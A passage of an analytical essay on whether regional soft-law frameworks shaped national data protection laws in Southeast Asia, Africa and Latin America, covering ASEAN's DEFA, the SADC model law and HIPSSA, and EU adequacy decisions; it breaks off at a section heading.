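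Data localization rules, which require data to be stored or processed inside the country, come from neither the ASEAN framework nor the GDPR. Indonesia requires government agencies and their partners to keep their systems and data in the country. Vietnam went further and, from October 2022, required businesses that provide online services to store user data locally. Le and colleagues report that Vietnam's 2025 statute takes a more open approach to transfers, after criticism that local storage would hold back the digital economy, and that a draft cybersecurity law dropped the storage requirement. The ASEAN framework gave governments no reason to avoid such rules, because members can exempt matters of sovereignty, national security or public policy from it.

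The same paragraph lets a member exempt any government activity. Malaysia's 2010 law already exempted its federal and state governments, and Malaysia could join the framework without changing this. The Philippines, whose law covers public bodies, did not have to change anything either.

### Selective borrowing from Europe

Le and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the source of the newer rules. They used legal analysis, without similarity scores, to compare the GDPR with the statutes and regulations of Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. They call the result "selective translation". Governments adopted the GDPR's principles, many of its individual rights and its idea of large fines, but kept their own institutions and security rules.

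Indonesia can fine a company up to 2 percent of its annual revenue, and Singapore up to 10 percent of turnover. The GDPR requires an independent authority to supervise compliance, but Indonesia gave that task to its communications ministry, with a separate agency still to come, and Vietnam gave it to the Ministry of Public Security. Vietnam's 2025 statute also requires the people it protects to look after their own data, respect other people's, and give accurate information when they consent to its use. Neither the GDPR nor the ASEAN framework has a comparable list of duties. This looks like the local reworking of foreign ideas that Acharya describes, except that the ideas came from Europe rather than ASEAN.

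The study distinguishes three channels of European influence. Companies that serve European customers have to follow EU rules, officials and experts absorb shared ideas about good practice, and trade agreements with the EU contain commitments on data protection. Its best evidence is that Thailand and Indonesia acknowledged the European model in their legislative materials, which is close to a drafting record. The evidence for the influence of the EU market is weaker. Le and colleagues note that the EU accounted for 7.1 percent of Thailand's trade in goods in 2023. That share is modest, and trade in goods is a poor measure of how much personal data moves between the two.

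China's 2021 data protection law combines GDPR-style rights with data localization and wide state access, and Le and colleagues treat it as a competing model. A Southeast Asian government that drafted its law after 2021 could therefore have picked up European rules from the Chinese law instead of directly from the GDPR. Checking this would require comparing the wording of all three sets of laws, because a comparison with the GDPR alone can't show which one the government drew on.

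Le and colleagues also argue that the three early laws drew more on common law and on OECD and APEC guidelines than on the EU. That seems wrong for Malaysia's equipment test, at least. Whether the early drafters drew on the OECD, the EU or APEC, they did so before ASEAN had its own text.

### The differences that remain

Watanabe and colleagues examine how the same laws affect a company that operates in several ASEAN countries. They found that the only right people have in every country with a general law is the right to see the data an organization holds about them. Cambodia, Indonesia and Malaysia require at least some companies to register before they process data. Only some countries require companies to appoint a data protection officer. All ten require companies to report breaches in at least some sectors, but the authority, deadline and required information differ between countries.

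They give the example of a company whose home country lets it process customer data to fulfill a contract. If it expands into a country that requires explicit consent, it has to notify its customers, collect their consent, and rewrite its privacy policy and internal procedures. Both countries' laws may nevertheless satisfy ASEAN's 2016 principles.

Government access to data is another gap. All ten countries let public authorities obtain information from companies under some conditions, but Watanabe and colleagues found none with the explicit safeguards they see in EU and US law. This makes it harder for members to trust one another with their citizens' data, even if their statutes are otherwise similar.

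The mapping describes a single moment, so it cannot show whether the gaps were narrowing. It was also meant to recommend provisions for ASEAN's planned digital economy agreement, which was a reason to emphasize obstacles. Even so, the list is hard to reconcile with the idea that eight years of shared principles had aligned the region's rules. The countries did become more alike in important ways, but mostly on points the framework left out, and they continued to differ on many of the details it left to national law.

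### The move to a binding agreement

ASEAN opened negotiations on the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) on 3 September 2023. After fourteen rounds, ASEAN (2025) announced on 24 October 2025 that it had "substantially" concluded the talks. The announcement was premature, since the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld reported early in 2026 that delegates were still negotiating several articles while legal experts reviewed those already agreed. On 7 May 2026 economic ministers ordered their officials to settle the remaining issues, and they did so at a meeting on 27–29 May, according to ASEAN (2026).

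Ministers signed the agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026, and it will take effect 180 days later, in mid-May 2027. Cepeda reports that it will replace ASEAN's 2019 agreement on electronic commerce. The new agreement covers digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. Ranosa-Joshi (2026), in *Asean’s economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*, calls it ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy.

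It is harder to say how much ASEAN's digital economy pact requires of anyone, because ASEAN negotiated it in private. In October 2025 a coalition of civil society groups complained that it could not see the drafts. The Consumers' Association of Penang published the coalition's letter as *ASEAN Civil Society Urges Transparency and Public Engagement* (2025). Liang reports in *Civil society groups question ASEAN's digital economy pact* (2026) that such groups were still asking for the text in September 2026. The day after the signing, labor groups again criticized the lack of transparency, according to the Daily Tribune's *DEFA* news page. ASEAN does not appear to have published the text by early December 2026, so outsiders do not know the pact's exceptions or its procedure for disputes.

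Forecasts made before the signing suggest that the exceptions are wide. The Japan External Trade Organization (JETRO), a government agency, expected them to resemble those in the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a trade pact between ASEAN's members and five other Asia-Pacific countries. RCEP lets a government restrict data flows for a "legitimate public policy" and decide for itself whether the restriction is necessary. JETRO's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2026) therefore predicted that members would keep their existing data localization rules and that companies would continue to deal with each country separately. A June 2026 article on wired-gov, a British public-sector news site, likewise predicted a ban only on "unnecessary" data localization.

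The dispute procedure may be light too. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN’s New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* expected the agreement to rely more on coordination, training and gradual implementation than on formal rulings. If both forecasts are right, a country that restricts data flows could declare its restriction necessary, and its neighbors would have few ways to contest it. The treaty would be formally binding but would do little to change the incentives in the prisoner's dilemma.

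### Letting ready members go first

DEFA follows the "ASEAN Minus X" approach, so members that are ready for an initiative can start without the others. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, told reporters after the signing that this would keep ASEAN from moving at the pace of its slowest member. He gave the example of a group of countries allowing data to flow between them in certain sectors, with safeguards for privacy, business secrets and national security.

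This could produce deep agreement among a few countries much sooner than requiring unanimity would, but it could also leave most of the region as it was. Eleven members form 55 pairs. If four of them agree on common rules for, say, health data, those rules cover 6 pairs, or about 11 percent. They would cover 21 pairs with seven members and 36 with nine, so much depends on whether the remaining members have a reason to join.

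A successful group can supply that reason, because each new member gains access to all the existing ones. But the countries that join last would have to accept rules that others wrote, probably with the richer members' companies and regulators in mind. And if several groups form around different rules, the region could have more systems than it does now.

### Why AI was easier to settle than data

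The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports that by October 2025 the negotiators had largely settled the provisions on AI, cybersecurity, online safety, competition and the movement of skilled workers. The provisions on data flows, personal data protection, digital identity and digital payments took longer.

One would expect the reverse if shared principles were the main source of agreement, because ASEAN had endorsed principles on personal data in 2016 and issued its first guide on AI only in 2024. The foundation's explanation is that the early provisions dealt with broad principles and cooperation, whereas the late ones affected existing laws and the authority of national regulators. JETRO similarly expected the AI provisions to promote the exchange of good practice without imposing obligations, partly because most members had no AI law of their own.

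The quick agreement on AI is poor evidence that ASEAN's members want the same AI rules. They may have agreed quickly because they promised little, as Downs and colleagues would argue. A more hopeful explanation is that countries find it easier to agree on rules for a field before they have statutes, ministries and companies with an interest in keeping things as they are. Both explanations could be true, and it will become clear how much each matters only when someone proposes an AI obligation that costs money.

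### Did soft law prepare the agreement?

Ten years of voluntary frameworks may have made a binding agreement possible. ASEAN itself said in May 2026 that DEFA builds on earlier regional work, including initiatives on cross-border data. There is also some continuity in method, since the 2016 framework already provided for separate agreements between two or more members.

The other reading is that ASEAN needed a treaty because its voluntary texts had not removed the important differences between national laws. Watanabe and colleagues' mapping supports this directly. Dinh Ton and Vu, in *Harmonization of Data Regulation*, also name divergent national laws as an obstacle for DEFA to address. Even the hopes Ranosa-Joshi describes, for lower compliance costs and more predictable data transfers, imply that companies did not already have these things.

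The evidence on the content of national laws better supports the second reading. A weaker version of the first could still be true, in which soft law gave officials a common vocabulary and the habit of working together but did not align their statutes. The negotiating records, which nobody outside the talks has seen, could show whether the 2016 principles served as a starting point for the articles on personal data.

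ASEAN's members had also gained experience from binding agreements. DFAT's *Chapter 10 Electronic Commerce* shows that their trade agreement with Australia and New Zealand has articles on data transfers and on where companies may keep their computers. RCEP and the 2019 electronic commerce agreement also came before DEFA. Negotiators may have learned more from drafting these treaty clauses than from a non-binding framework. Members also had an economic motive. ASEAN cites studies in which the agreement doubles the region's digital economy to $2 trillion by 2030. An industry forecast that Cepeda reports is much lower, with the total passing $1 trillion only by 2035.

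Work on soft law continued during the treaty talks. In January 2026, while officials were still arguing over data flows, ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the results of a project on cross-border cloud computing. The Asian Business Law Institute (2025) had written another regional framework for that project, covering data transfers and the protection of exported data.

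## Africa: where did the shared wording come from?

Africa has several regional texts on data protection that differ in legal force, which allows a comparison that isn't possible in Southeast Asia, where there is only one framework. ECOWAS has a binding act, SADC and ECCAS have voluntary model laws, and the EAC has recommendations. Many African countries also have national laws to compare with these texts. Cape Verde passed the first in 2001, and Makulilo, in *Data Privacy in Africa*, counts 36 countries with such a law by 2024. Raji gives a later figure of about 38 out of 55.

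In *Data Protection*, a set of slides for a conference in Accra, the legal scholars Cottier and Greenleaf (2022) compared 35 of these laws with the regional texts. They used a checklist of 38 features, grouped into generations by which European text made each feature standard.

| Generation | European source | Examples | In African national laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Council of Europe convention, 1981 | Security, right of correction | Nearly everywhere |
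| Second | EU directive, 1995 | Independent authority, extra protection for sensitive data | Widespread |
| Third | GDPR and the Council of Europe's updated convention | Breach notification, right to be forgotten | Mainly in recent laws |
| Third, GDPR only | GDPR | Data portability, fines based on turnover | Here and there |

All 35 laws give people a right to correct their data, 34 give them a right to see it, 33 require reasonable security and 32 limit what organizations may collect. African laws are very similar by this measure, but the similarity is little help in identifying the drafters' sources, because all four rules go back to the 1981 convention and the regional texts repeat most of them.

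The third-generation rules are more informative. They appear mostly in newer laws, such as those of Kenya, Uganda, Rwanda, Egypt and Algeria, and in recently revised ones, such as those of Benin, Burkina Faso and Cape Verde. The last three countries belonged to ECOWAS, whose 2010 act stops at the second generation. Their revisions went beyond the regional text toward the GDPR, as Singapore's did.

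Cottier and Greenleaf warn that they compared only the texts, and even those can be read differently. In one of their tables, the SADC model law has six of seven first-generation features, the ECOWAS act has five and the Malabo Convention has four, which would make the SADC model law, a voluntary text, the most complete of the three. But the table lists no ECOWAS rule on notifying people about the use of their data, whereas King'ori finds a right to information in the same act. Another reader could easily have counted that right as a notification rule, which would give ECOWAS six features, the same as SADC.

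The slides list a few unusual features of African national laws, including protection for the privacy of the dead and special rules on linking files. They list none for the regional texts, so it is hard to tell whether a national law followed a regional text or a European one.

### From France to the Malabo Convention

Cottier and Greenleaf propose that the shared wording descends from France's data protection law of 1978 and the EU directive of 1995. In their account, Senegal drew on both for its 2008 law, ECOWAS drew on Senegal's law for its 2010 act, and the African Union drew on the ECOWAS act for the Malabo Convention of 2014.

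The last step, from the ECOWAS act to the convention, has independent support. King'ori finds that the wording of the convention's principles resembles the ECOWAS act more closely than any other regional text, and both ban direct marketing without consent. For the step from Senegal to ECOWAS, the slides give little evidence beyond the order of the dates. If that step is right, Senegal's law, like Singapore's, matches the regional text because it came first, and the match should not count as a success for ECOWAS.

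The clearest evidence of copying is a French sentence in Article 28 of Senegal's law, which Cottier and Greenleaf also found in the laws of seven other countries: Algeria, Benin, Burkina Faso, Congo-Brazzaville, Gabon, Guinea and Mauritania. The sentence allows organizations to link separate data files, such as a tax register and a health register, only if this causes no discrimination and doesn't take away any rights or safeguards of the people concerned.

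Only three of the seven (Benin, Burkina Faso and Guinea) belonged to ECOWAS, so the other four had no duty to follow its act. All eight countries write laws in French, however, and Cottier and Greenleaf argue that a shared official language encourages drafters to copy and paste. "Official" is slightly too narrow, since French is a working language of government in Algeria and Mauritania but not an official one. The argument still holds, because drafters need a text that the ministry can use without translating it.

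French-speaking countries also share institutions. Many set up independent commissions modeled on France's regulator, the CNIL, and these authorities exchange advice through their own association. A drafter in Gabon could therefore have received the sentence from Senegal, another African country or a French-speaking adviser. The shared sentence shows that drafters borrow directly from other countries' statutes, even across regional communities, but it doesn't prove that the rest of these laws match.

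### A binding act beside a voluntary model

If legal force mattered a great deal, ECOWAS members should have legislated more often than SADC members. The slides give these totals for 2022:

| Group of countries | Regional text | With a law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOWAS | Binding act | 11 of 15 | 73% |
| SADC | Voluntary model law | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| ECCAS and EAC | Voluntary model law; recommendations | 8 of 15 | 53% |
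| North and northeast Africa | None | 4 of 12 | 33% |

The groups add up to 33 laws instead of 35. The detailed lists also include Mauritania, which is no longer an ECOWAS member, and an eleventh SADC country, probably Malawi, which passed a general data protection act only in 2024. SADC has 16 members, but the slides seem to assign each country to one group, so states that also belong to ECCAS or the EAC may be listed under those groups instead.

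The binding act's small lead has since disappeared. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, which all have laws, left ECOWAS, so on King'ori's list 8 of the 12 remaining members have one, or 67 percent. In SADC, Tanzania passed a law in 2022 and Malawi followed, which brings the total to at least 12 of 16, or 75 percent. MISA, the Media Institute of Southern Africa, already counted at least 12 in 2023, but it also named five members without a law, which makes at least 17 countries in a bloc of 16.

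These shares can't isolate the effect of legal force, because some of the laws are older than the regional texts they are compared with. Cape Verde and Senegal legislated before the ECOWAS act, and Seychelles, Mauritius, Angola and Lesotho passed their first laws before SADC published its model in 2012. The groups also differ in language, wealth and outside commitments. Senegal, Cape Verde, Mauritius, Morocco and Tunisia, for example, have all joined the Council of Europe's binding data protection convention. The low figure for north and northeast Africa doesn't show that regional texts help either, because the area includes Libya, Somalia and Sudan, where civil wars have taken priority over this kind of legislation.

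In the earlier *Comparing African Data Privacy Laws* (2020), Greenleaf and Cottier gave ECOWAS more credit. They wrote that eleven members had enacted laws in compliance with its act, and they judged that regional agreements and model laws had so far had more practical effect than the Malabo Convention. Ghana's law casts doubt on the first claim. Article 36 of the ECOWAS act allows personal data to leave the community only for countries with adequate protection. Ghana passed its law in 2012, two years after the act, without any general rules for transfers abroad. Its government was still proposing them in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa's Data Protection Reforms*. Ghana was therefore counted as a success even though its law lacked one of the main rules of a binding act.

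### HIPSSA and the SADC model law

The SADC and ECCAS model laws are similar because one project produced both. HIPSSA (Support for Harmonization of the ICT Policies in Sub-Saharan Africa) began in 2008 and covered electronic transactions, data protection and cybercrime. The EU paid for it, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, ran it. ECOWAS had worked with the EU and ITU from 2005, and Greenleaf and Cottier describe the ECOWAS act as the pilot for the later model laws, which improved on it.

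The project also sent experts to individual countries to train officials, review existing law and help write bills. ITU's *Republic of Zimbabwe* lists a data protection bill among the materials for a mission to Harare in July 2013, and ITU's *Republic of Namibia* lists draft legislation for a mission to Windhoek in the same month. Both missions were titled "national transposition" of the SADC model laws, which shows that they were meant to turn the regional text into statute.

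ITU's *Key Performance Indicator (KPI)* (2013) shows that seven of the fifteen countries in its table had received this help with data protection by October 2013. The ITU marked the work as complete in six of them and 75 percent complete in Liberia.

| Country | Data protection law |
|---|---|
| Lesotho | 2011, before the missions |
| Rwanda | 2021 |
| Zambia | 2021 |
| Zimbabwe | 2021 |
| Tanzania | 2022 |
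| Namibia | Still a draft in 2023 |
| Liberia | None by early 2024 |

Four of the seven countries did not pass a law until eight or nine years after the ITU finished its work. The soft-law view allows for slow effects, and a bill that spends years in a ministry can still supply the wording when parliament acts. But the GDPR took effect in the meantime, so the drafters had a newer and more prominent text to draw on by the time they finished.

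Researchers disagree on how much of the SADC model law survived. Ferreira (2021), in *Harmonisation of Data Protection Regimes in the Southern African Development Community*, a master's dissertation at the University of Cape Town, concluded that no member had enacted a law based on it. What likeness there was came from the EU's 1995 directive:

- South Africa used the directive and the OECD's privacy guidelines.
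- Angola used the directive and Portuguese law.
- Madagascar relied mainly on the directive.
- Seychelles had copied a British act of 1984 that Britain itself later repealed.
- Lesotho took most from South Africa, its main trading partner, and some from the model law and the directive.
- Mauritius turned to the GDPR when it replaced its law in 2017, bypassing the model law altogether.

In the dissertation, Ferreira named Zimbabwe and Tanzania as the two countries with draft bills based on the model law. Both have since legislated, but that alone doesn't show whether the final acts kept the drafts' wording.

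MISA, by contrast, writes that the model law "informed" most data protection laws in the region. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, since a drafter can consult a text without using it as a base. But the difference matters, because if "informed" only means that officials had read the model law, MISA's claim would be consistent with almost any outcome.

Some critics with no reason to promote HIPSSA also think it had an effect. The *Digital Rights Landscape in SADC Report*, from the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights, blames the project's flawed framework for rights violations in some of the region's new cyber laws. This complaint concerns cyber laws in general, so it can't establish what effect HIPSSA had on data protection laws.

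HIPSSA also makes the soft-law and skeptical views harder to separate. European money paid for the SADC model law, European experts helped write it, and much of its content came from an EU directive. If Zimbabwe's act follows the model, supporters of soft law can credit SADC, and skeptics can credit the EU. HIPSSA provided free drafting help as well, which a ministry with two or three lawyers may have valued more than the regional standard that came with it. Such a ministry would perhaps have accepted a different standard just as readily.

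After HIPSSA, the same partners (the AU, the EU and the ITU) started a joint project in 2017 that, among other things, measured how closely the continent's data protection laws had aligned, according to *African Data Protection Laws* (Atuguba, Hennemann and colleagues, 2024). The book's introduction describes the earlier national laws as transplants of foreign ones, but argues that the AU has since developed its own approach.

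### Tracing one rule

A provision that appears in only one regional text is a better test of where a national law's wording came from than overall similarity. Among the African regional texts that Cottier and Greenleaf compared, only the SADC model law requires organizations to report data breaches. Article 25 of ITU's *Draft Southern African Development Community (SADC) Model Law on Data Protection* (2011) requires the organization responsible for the data to notify the authority "without any undue delay" of any security breach affecting the data. A contractor that processes the data must notify that organization.

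If the model law shaped national laws, the rule should be more common inside SADC than outside. On the slides, 17 of the 35 countries have it:

| | With a breach rule | Without | Share with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SADC members | 7 | 4 | 64% |
| Other countries | 10 | 14 | 42% |

The 22-percentage-point gap is in the direction that the soft-law view predicts, but the numbers are small. With two fewer adopters, SADC's share would drop to 45 percent and the gap would almost disappear. If the 17 adopters were distributed at random among the 35 countries, SADC would have seven or more of them about one time in five.

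The dates of the laws weaken the case further. This table sorts ten of the eleven SADC countries by the date of the law in force when Cottier and Greenleaf compared them. It leaves out Malawi, which then had no breach rule or general data protection act.

| Date of the law | With a breach rule | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2012 model law | Lesotho | Angola, Seychelles |
| Between the model law and the GDPR | South Africa | Madagascar |
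| After the EU adopted the GDPR | Botswana, Eswatini, Mauritius, Zambia, Zimbabwe | None |

Five of the seven adopters legislated after the EU adopted the GDPR, which contains the same duty. Any of them could have taken it from either the model law or the GDPR, and Mauritius was openly following the GDPR. The middle row is the most useful because it covers the years when the model law was available and the GDPR was not. South Africa included the duty, but its bill had been before parliament since 2009. Madagascar, which started from the EU's old directive, left it out. The model law may have influenced Lesotho's act, since a draft already existed in 2011, but the act's main source was South African.

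Countries outside SADC could also find the rule elsewhere. Ghana adopted it in 2012, before the GDPR, although the ECOWAS act did not call for it. Other adopters outside SADC include Kenya, Uganda, Rwanda, Egypt and Algeria, whose laws are all recent enough to reflect the GDPR. The EAC's framework had recommended that its members follow international best practice but did not define it, which encouraged them to look abroad.

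Cottier and Greenleaf trace the breach-notification rule to a California law of 2003 and suggest that it reached Africa through European channels, including early drafts of the GDPR. Those drafts may have come too late to influence the SADC model law. Its draft is dated March 2011 (though it also carries a 2012 copyright notice), and the European Commission did not publish its GDPR proposal until January 2012. A 2009 change to EU telecommunications law, which required phone and internet companies to report breaches, is a likelier European source, and a telecommunications agency would have known it well.

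Seychelles has since adopted a duty to report breaches, in a 2023 act that replaced a law it had never put into operation. The act also recognizes an international certification scheme for data transfers that is unrelated to SADC. The share of SADC members with a breach rule has therefore risen again, but the Seychelles act is hardly evidence for the model law's influence.

A better test would be whether the laws of Zimbabwe or Tanzania contain, in similar words, the model law's restriction on sending data to SADC members that have not adopted it. A match would be much stronger evidence of borrowing than any number of shared breach rules.

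### Measuring the wording

Checklists treat two differently worded rules as the same. McNicholas and Crum (2024), in *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, measured the wording of data protection laws from around the world. Their results come from a slide deck, which gives the main numbers but little detail on how they prepared the texts.

They used the same Jaccard formula as a checklist comparison, but applied it to n-grams, short runs of consecutive characters or words, instead of legal features. The average distance between two data protection laws was 0.752. In other words, of all the n-grams that appear in either law, about a quarter appear in both. To give the number a meaning, McNicholas and Crum also measured pairs of texts whose relationship is already known:

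| Pair of texts | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|
| A British copyright act of 1710 and itself | 0 |
| India's Companies Act of 1956 and Britain's of 1948 (known copying) | 0.541 |
| Singapore's corporate governance code of 2001 and Britain's of 2000 (known influence) | 0.632 |
| **Average pair of data protection laws** | **0.752** |
| The US Copyright Act of 1790 and the British act of 1710 (known influence) | 0.768 |
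| Italian and US rules on criminal procedure and evidence (known influence) | 0.921 |
| US and German tax rules for charities (unrelated) | 0.926 |

The average pair of data protection laws is about as close in wording as the first American copyright act was to its British forerunner. That is far from wholesale copying, but well within the range where one text has clearly shaped another. The scale doesn't separate distant texts well. The Italian and American rules, where influence is known, score almost the same as two unrelated tax laws, so a high distance doesn't rule out influence.

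About 14 percent of pairs of laws had a distance below 0.69, McNicholas and Crum's threshold for calling two laws similar. They find that the laws are becoming more alike as more countries adopt a simplified version of the European template. They also find that near-copies of other countries' rules are more common than ever. Countries now seem to copy from others in their region more than directly from the EU's directive or the GDPR.

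In the Caribbean, Antigua and Barbuda and Barbados both let organizations use personal data for the administration of justice, while Zambia and Zimbabwe, in southern Africa, both have a broader ground of public interest. But the two southern African laws also differ from each other. Zambia requires organizations to assess how their plans would affect privacy in three situations, which correspond to those in the GDPR, and Zimbabwe requires no such assessments. HIPSSA helped both countries with their bills, but Zambia's rule on assessments could only have come from the GDPR.

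Regional clusters of similar laws could come from regional frameworks or from the languages, legal traditions and consultants that neighbors share. The EU and ITU program that produced HIPSSA also covered the Caribbean, so both groups had regional model texts. But French-speaking African countries would probably form a cluster even if ECOWAS had never written its act, since the sentence on linking files spread well beyond ECOWAS. A measure of shared word runs also tends to group laws by language unless they are translated first. To isolate the framework's effect, a researcher would have to compare members with non-members that use the same language.

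McNicholas and Crum also argue, based on timing, that governments copy each other's laws without waiting to see how they work. The most similar pairs of data protection laws came an average of 3.5 years apart, compared with about 8.5 years for agreements on casinos between American states and Native American tribes, and 38.5 years for bills of rights with a shared legal origin. A new authority needs a few years to hire staff and decide its first cases, so a country that copies a law after 3.5 years can have seen only early results.

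This inference could be wrong, because two governments may pass similar laws at about the same time in response to the GDPR, without either copying the other. If McNicholas and Crum are right, though, their finding undermines one argument for soft law, that countries can try out different versions of a rule and learn from the results, since that requires some country to wait for those results.

### Similar laws without regional influence

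The Future of Privacy Forum describes the regional communities' influence on national laws as historically "minimal", based on a review of reforms in Angola, Botswana, Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius, Nigeria and Seychelles. Most of these reforms have domestic origins. Nigerian legislators want social media companies to open offices in the country. Kenya's plans partly follow a parliamentary inquiry into Worldcoin, a company that collected sensitive personal data there. Angola has proposed rules on using AI to judge whether people can repay loans, a practice already common on the continent. Mauritius hopes to attract more outsourcing work from Europe.

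The word "minimal" is a judgment not based on measurement, and the review concentrates on recent reforms, made when most countries already had a law to revise. A regional text would have mattered more ten or fifteen years ago, to a ministry drafting its first law. King'ori, writing for the same organization in early 2024, thought the regional model laws had in many ways inspired national authorities to begin their own work. A framework can lead governments to take up a subject yet have little influence on what the law contains.

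The low estimate of regional influence is compatible with McNicholas and Crum's clusters. Laws within a region can become similar because governments copy their neighbors, use the same advisers or start from the same European text, even if the regional framework plays only a small part. The French sentence and Ghana's statute both fit this account. The best remaining evidence for direct influence comes from the countries where HIPSSA drafted bills from the model law, especially Zimbabwe and Tanzania, but there the regional text came with experts and money.

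Regional bodies are now updating their texts. SADC plans to revise its model law, the AU plans to revise the Malabo Convention, and the EAC is working on a new data governance framework. ECOWAS has already revised its act, and the July 2026 version includes a duty to report breaches. Benin, Cape Verde and Ghana had that duty in their national laws by 2022, so on this point the regional text followed its members.

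## Latin America: regional standards or access to European data?

The European Commission has granted adequacy decisions to three Latin American countries, Argentina, Uruguay and Brazil, which lets personal data flow to them freely from the EU. The region also has two voluntary frameworks, from the Ibero-American Data Protection Network and the OAS. Either the prospect of an adequacy decision or these frameworks could explain why the region's newer laws resemble each other, and the two influences are hard to separate because Europeans helped shape the frameworks.

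### The two regional texts

In October 2016, heads of state at an Ibero-American summit asked the network (RIPD, from its Spanish name) for a proposal on cooperation in data protection. RIPD responded with its *Estándares de Protección de Datos Personales para los Estados Iberoamericanos* (2017). Mexico's data protection authority chaired the network at the time, and Spain's ran its secretariat. The *Estándares* draw on the network's 2007 harmonization guidelines, OECD and APEC texts, and the GDPR.

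Under the standards, each state should have a law that covers both companies and public bodies, gives people rights including data portability, and sets up an independent authority with enough money and staff. States don't have to report whether they have done any of this. The network follows up mostly by issuing further guidance, including model contracts.

RIPD's revised *Estándares de Protección de Datos de los Estados Iberoamericanos* (2026), approved on 26 May, add rules on brain data, children and automated systems. The stated purpose of the 2017 version was to make national rules homogeneous. The first article now refers to interoperability between national rules, although the preamble still calls for homogeneous ones. The preamble also describes the EU's framework as an obligatory and decisive reference for national laws in the region.

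The OAS text, *Principios Actualizados sobre la Privacidad y la Protección de Datos Personales* (OEA, 2021; OEA is the OAS's Spanish acronym), is shorter and more general. Its 13 principles cover matters such as consent, the purposes of data use and transfers abroad. The OAS's committee of jurists adopted them in April 2021, after consulting the Ibero-American network. EUROsociAL+ (2021), an EU cooperation program, reports that it also took part in the drafting. The same few specialists work on several of these texts. The Superintendence of Industry and Commerce's *Colombia participated in the OAS Webinar* credits the principle on data protection authorities to Nelson Remolina, then Colombia's deputy superintendent for data protection. He later wrote the study behind the proposed revision of the Ibero-American standards.

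### How a country obtains an adequacy decision

To grant an adequacy decision, the Commission must find that a country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, a test that the EU's Court of Justice set in 2015. The country doesn't have to copy the GDPR. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The government and the Commission hold talks, which can last for years.
2. The Commission studies the country's law, its regulator, its courts and the access that police and intelligence agencies have to data. It also considers the country's international commitments.
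3. The Commission publishes a draft decision.
4. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, gives a non-binding opinion.
5. A committee of EU governments votes on the draft.
6. The Commission adopts the decision and reviews it at least every four years. It can suspend or repeal the decision, and the Court of Justice can annul it.

The formal part of the EU's adequacy process for Brazil took less than five months, from its launch in September 2025 to the decision in late January 2026 (Kanstinger, 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*). The European Data Protection Board had pointed to the close alignment between Brazil's law and the GDPR. Brazil adopted a matching decision for data sent to the EU.

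For companies, the main benefit of the adequacy decisions between Brazil and the EU is less paperwork. Before January 2026, they needed contractual clauses or another approved tool for each transfer of personal data, a requirement that MediaLaws' *Brazil and EU mutual adequacy decisions* describes as a source of complexity. A Brazilian company that offers services to people in the EU must still follow the GDPR.

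Argentina obtained its adequacy decision in 2003, three years after passing its law, and Uruguay obtained one in 2012, four years after passing its own. The Commission confirmed both in January 2024 after reviewing them under the GDPR. According to CEPA, a think tank, Argentina kept its status with a law from 2000 that does not require impact assessments. A 2023 government bill to replace that law stalled in Congress. Adequacy may therefore be a better incentive to pass a law than to update one, although Uruguay did amend its law in 2018.

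The prospect of an EU adequacy decision can't explain every data protection law in the region. Mexico, Peru, Colombia and Costa Rica all passed general data protection laws between 2010 and 2012 and still have no adequacy decision. They may have hoped for one, but only three countries in the region have received one in more than twenty years, so the prospect is a weak reason for the rest to legislate.

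### Does joining a binding treaty help?

Three Latin American countries have joined Convention 108, the Council of Europe's binding data protection treaty of 1981: Uruguay in 2013, Mexico in 2018 and Argentina in 2019. *The European model* (Saliou, 2021) cites Eduardo Bertoni, a former head of Argentina's regulator, who argues that countries join partly to strengthen their case for an EU adequacy decision, which lets personal data flow freely from the EU. The GDPR's preamble supports his argument, since under it the Commission should take membership of the convention into account.

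The dates give the argument only limited support. Argentina and Uruguay had EU adequacy decisions before they joined Convention 108, and Brazil obtained one without joining. Mexico has been a party since 2018 and has no decision. Membership may have helped Argentina and Uruguay in the 2024 review, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for an adequacy decision.

Mexico also shows that a binding treaty can fail to preserve an independent supervisory authority. It had ratified a protocol to the convention that requires such an authority, and its own authority had chaired the network that wrote the Ibero-American standards, which call for the same. Despite the treaty and the standards, Mexico abolished its authority in 2025 and moved the work into a government ministry.

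### Laws older than the standards

The 2017 standards cannot have caused the laws of Argentina (2000), Uruguay (2008), Mexico (2010), Peru (2011) and Colombia (2012), because all five came earlier. The network's 2007 guidelines could have influenced all of these laws except Argentina's.

Some of the older rules clearly come from Europe. Mexico's 2011 regulation and Peru's 2013 regulation, which fill in the details of each country's law, apply to foreign companies that use equipment in the country. The EU's 1995 directive and Malaysia's law contain the same test.

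Other rules originated in Latin America. Boshe and Goberna Caride, in *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order*, trace the region's data protection to *habeas data*, a constitutional right to see, correct or challenge the information others hold about you. It developed in response to abuses under military governments, partly to help families search for relatives who had disappeared. Guatemala, Nicaragua and Brazil were among the first to add it to their constitutions, between 1985 and 1988.

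Boshe and Goberna Caride conclude that the region's laws are not entirely due to the EU. That seems right, though their emphasis on habeas data predating the 1995 directive is slightly misleading, since France's first data protection law and Convention 108 are older than habeas data. Their better evidence is that habeas data can reach further than European law. For example, the Dominican Republic's constitutional court ruled against a GDPR-like law because it restricted people's rights over data held by intelligence agencies.

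### Laws newer than the standards

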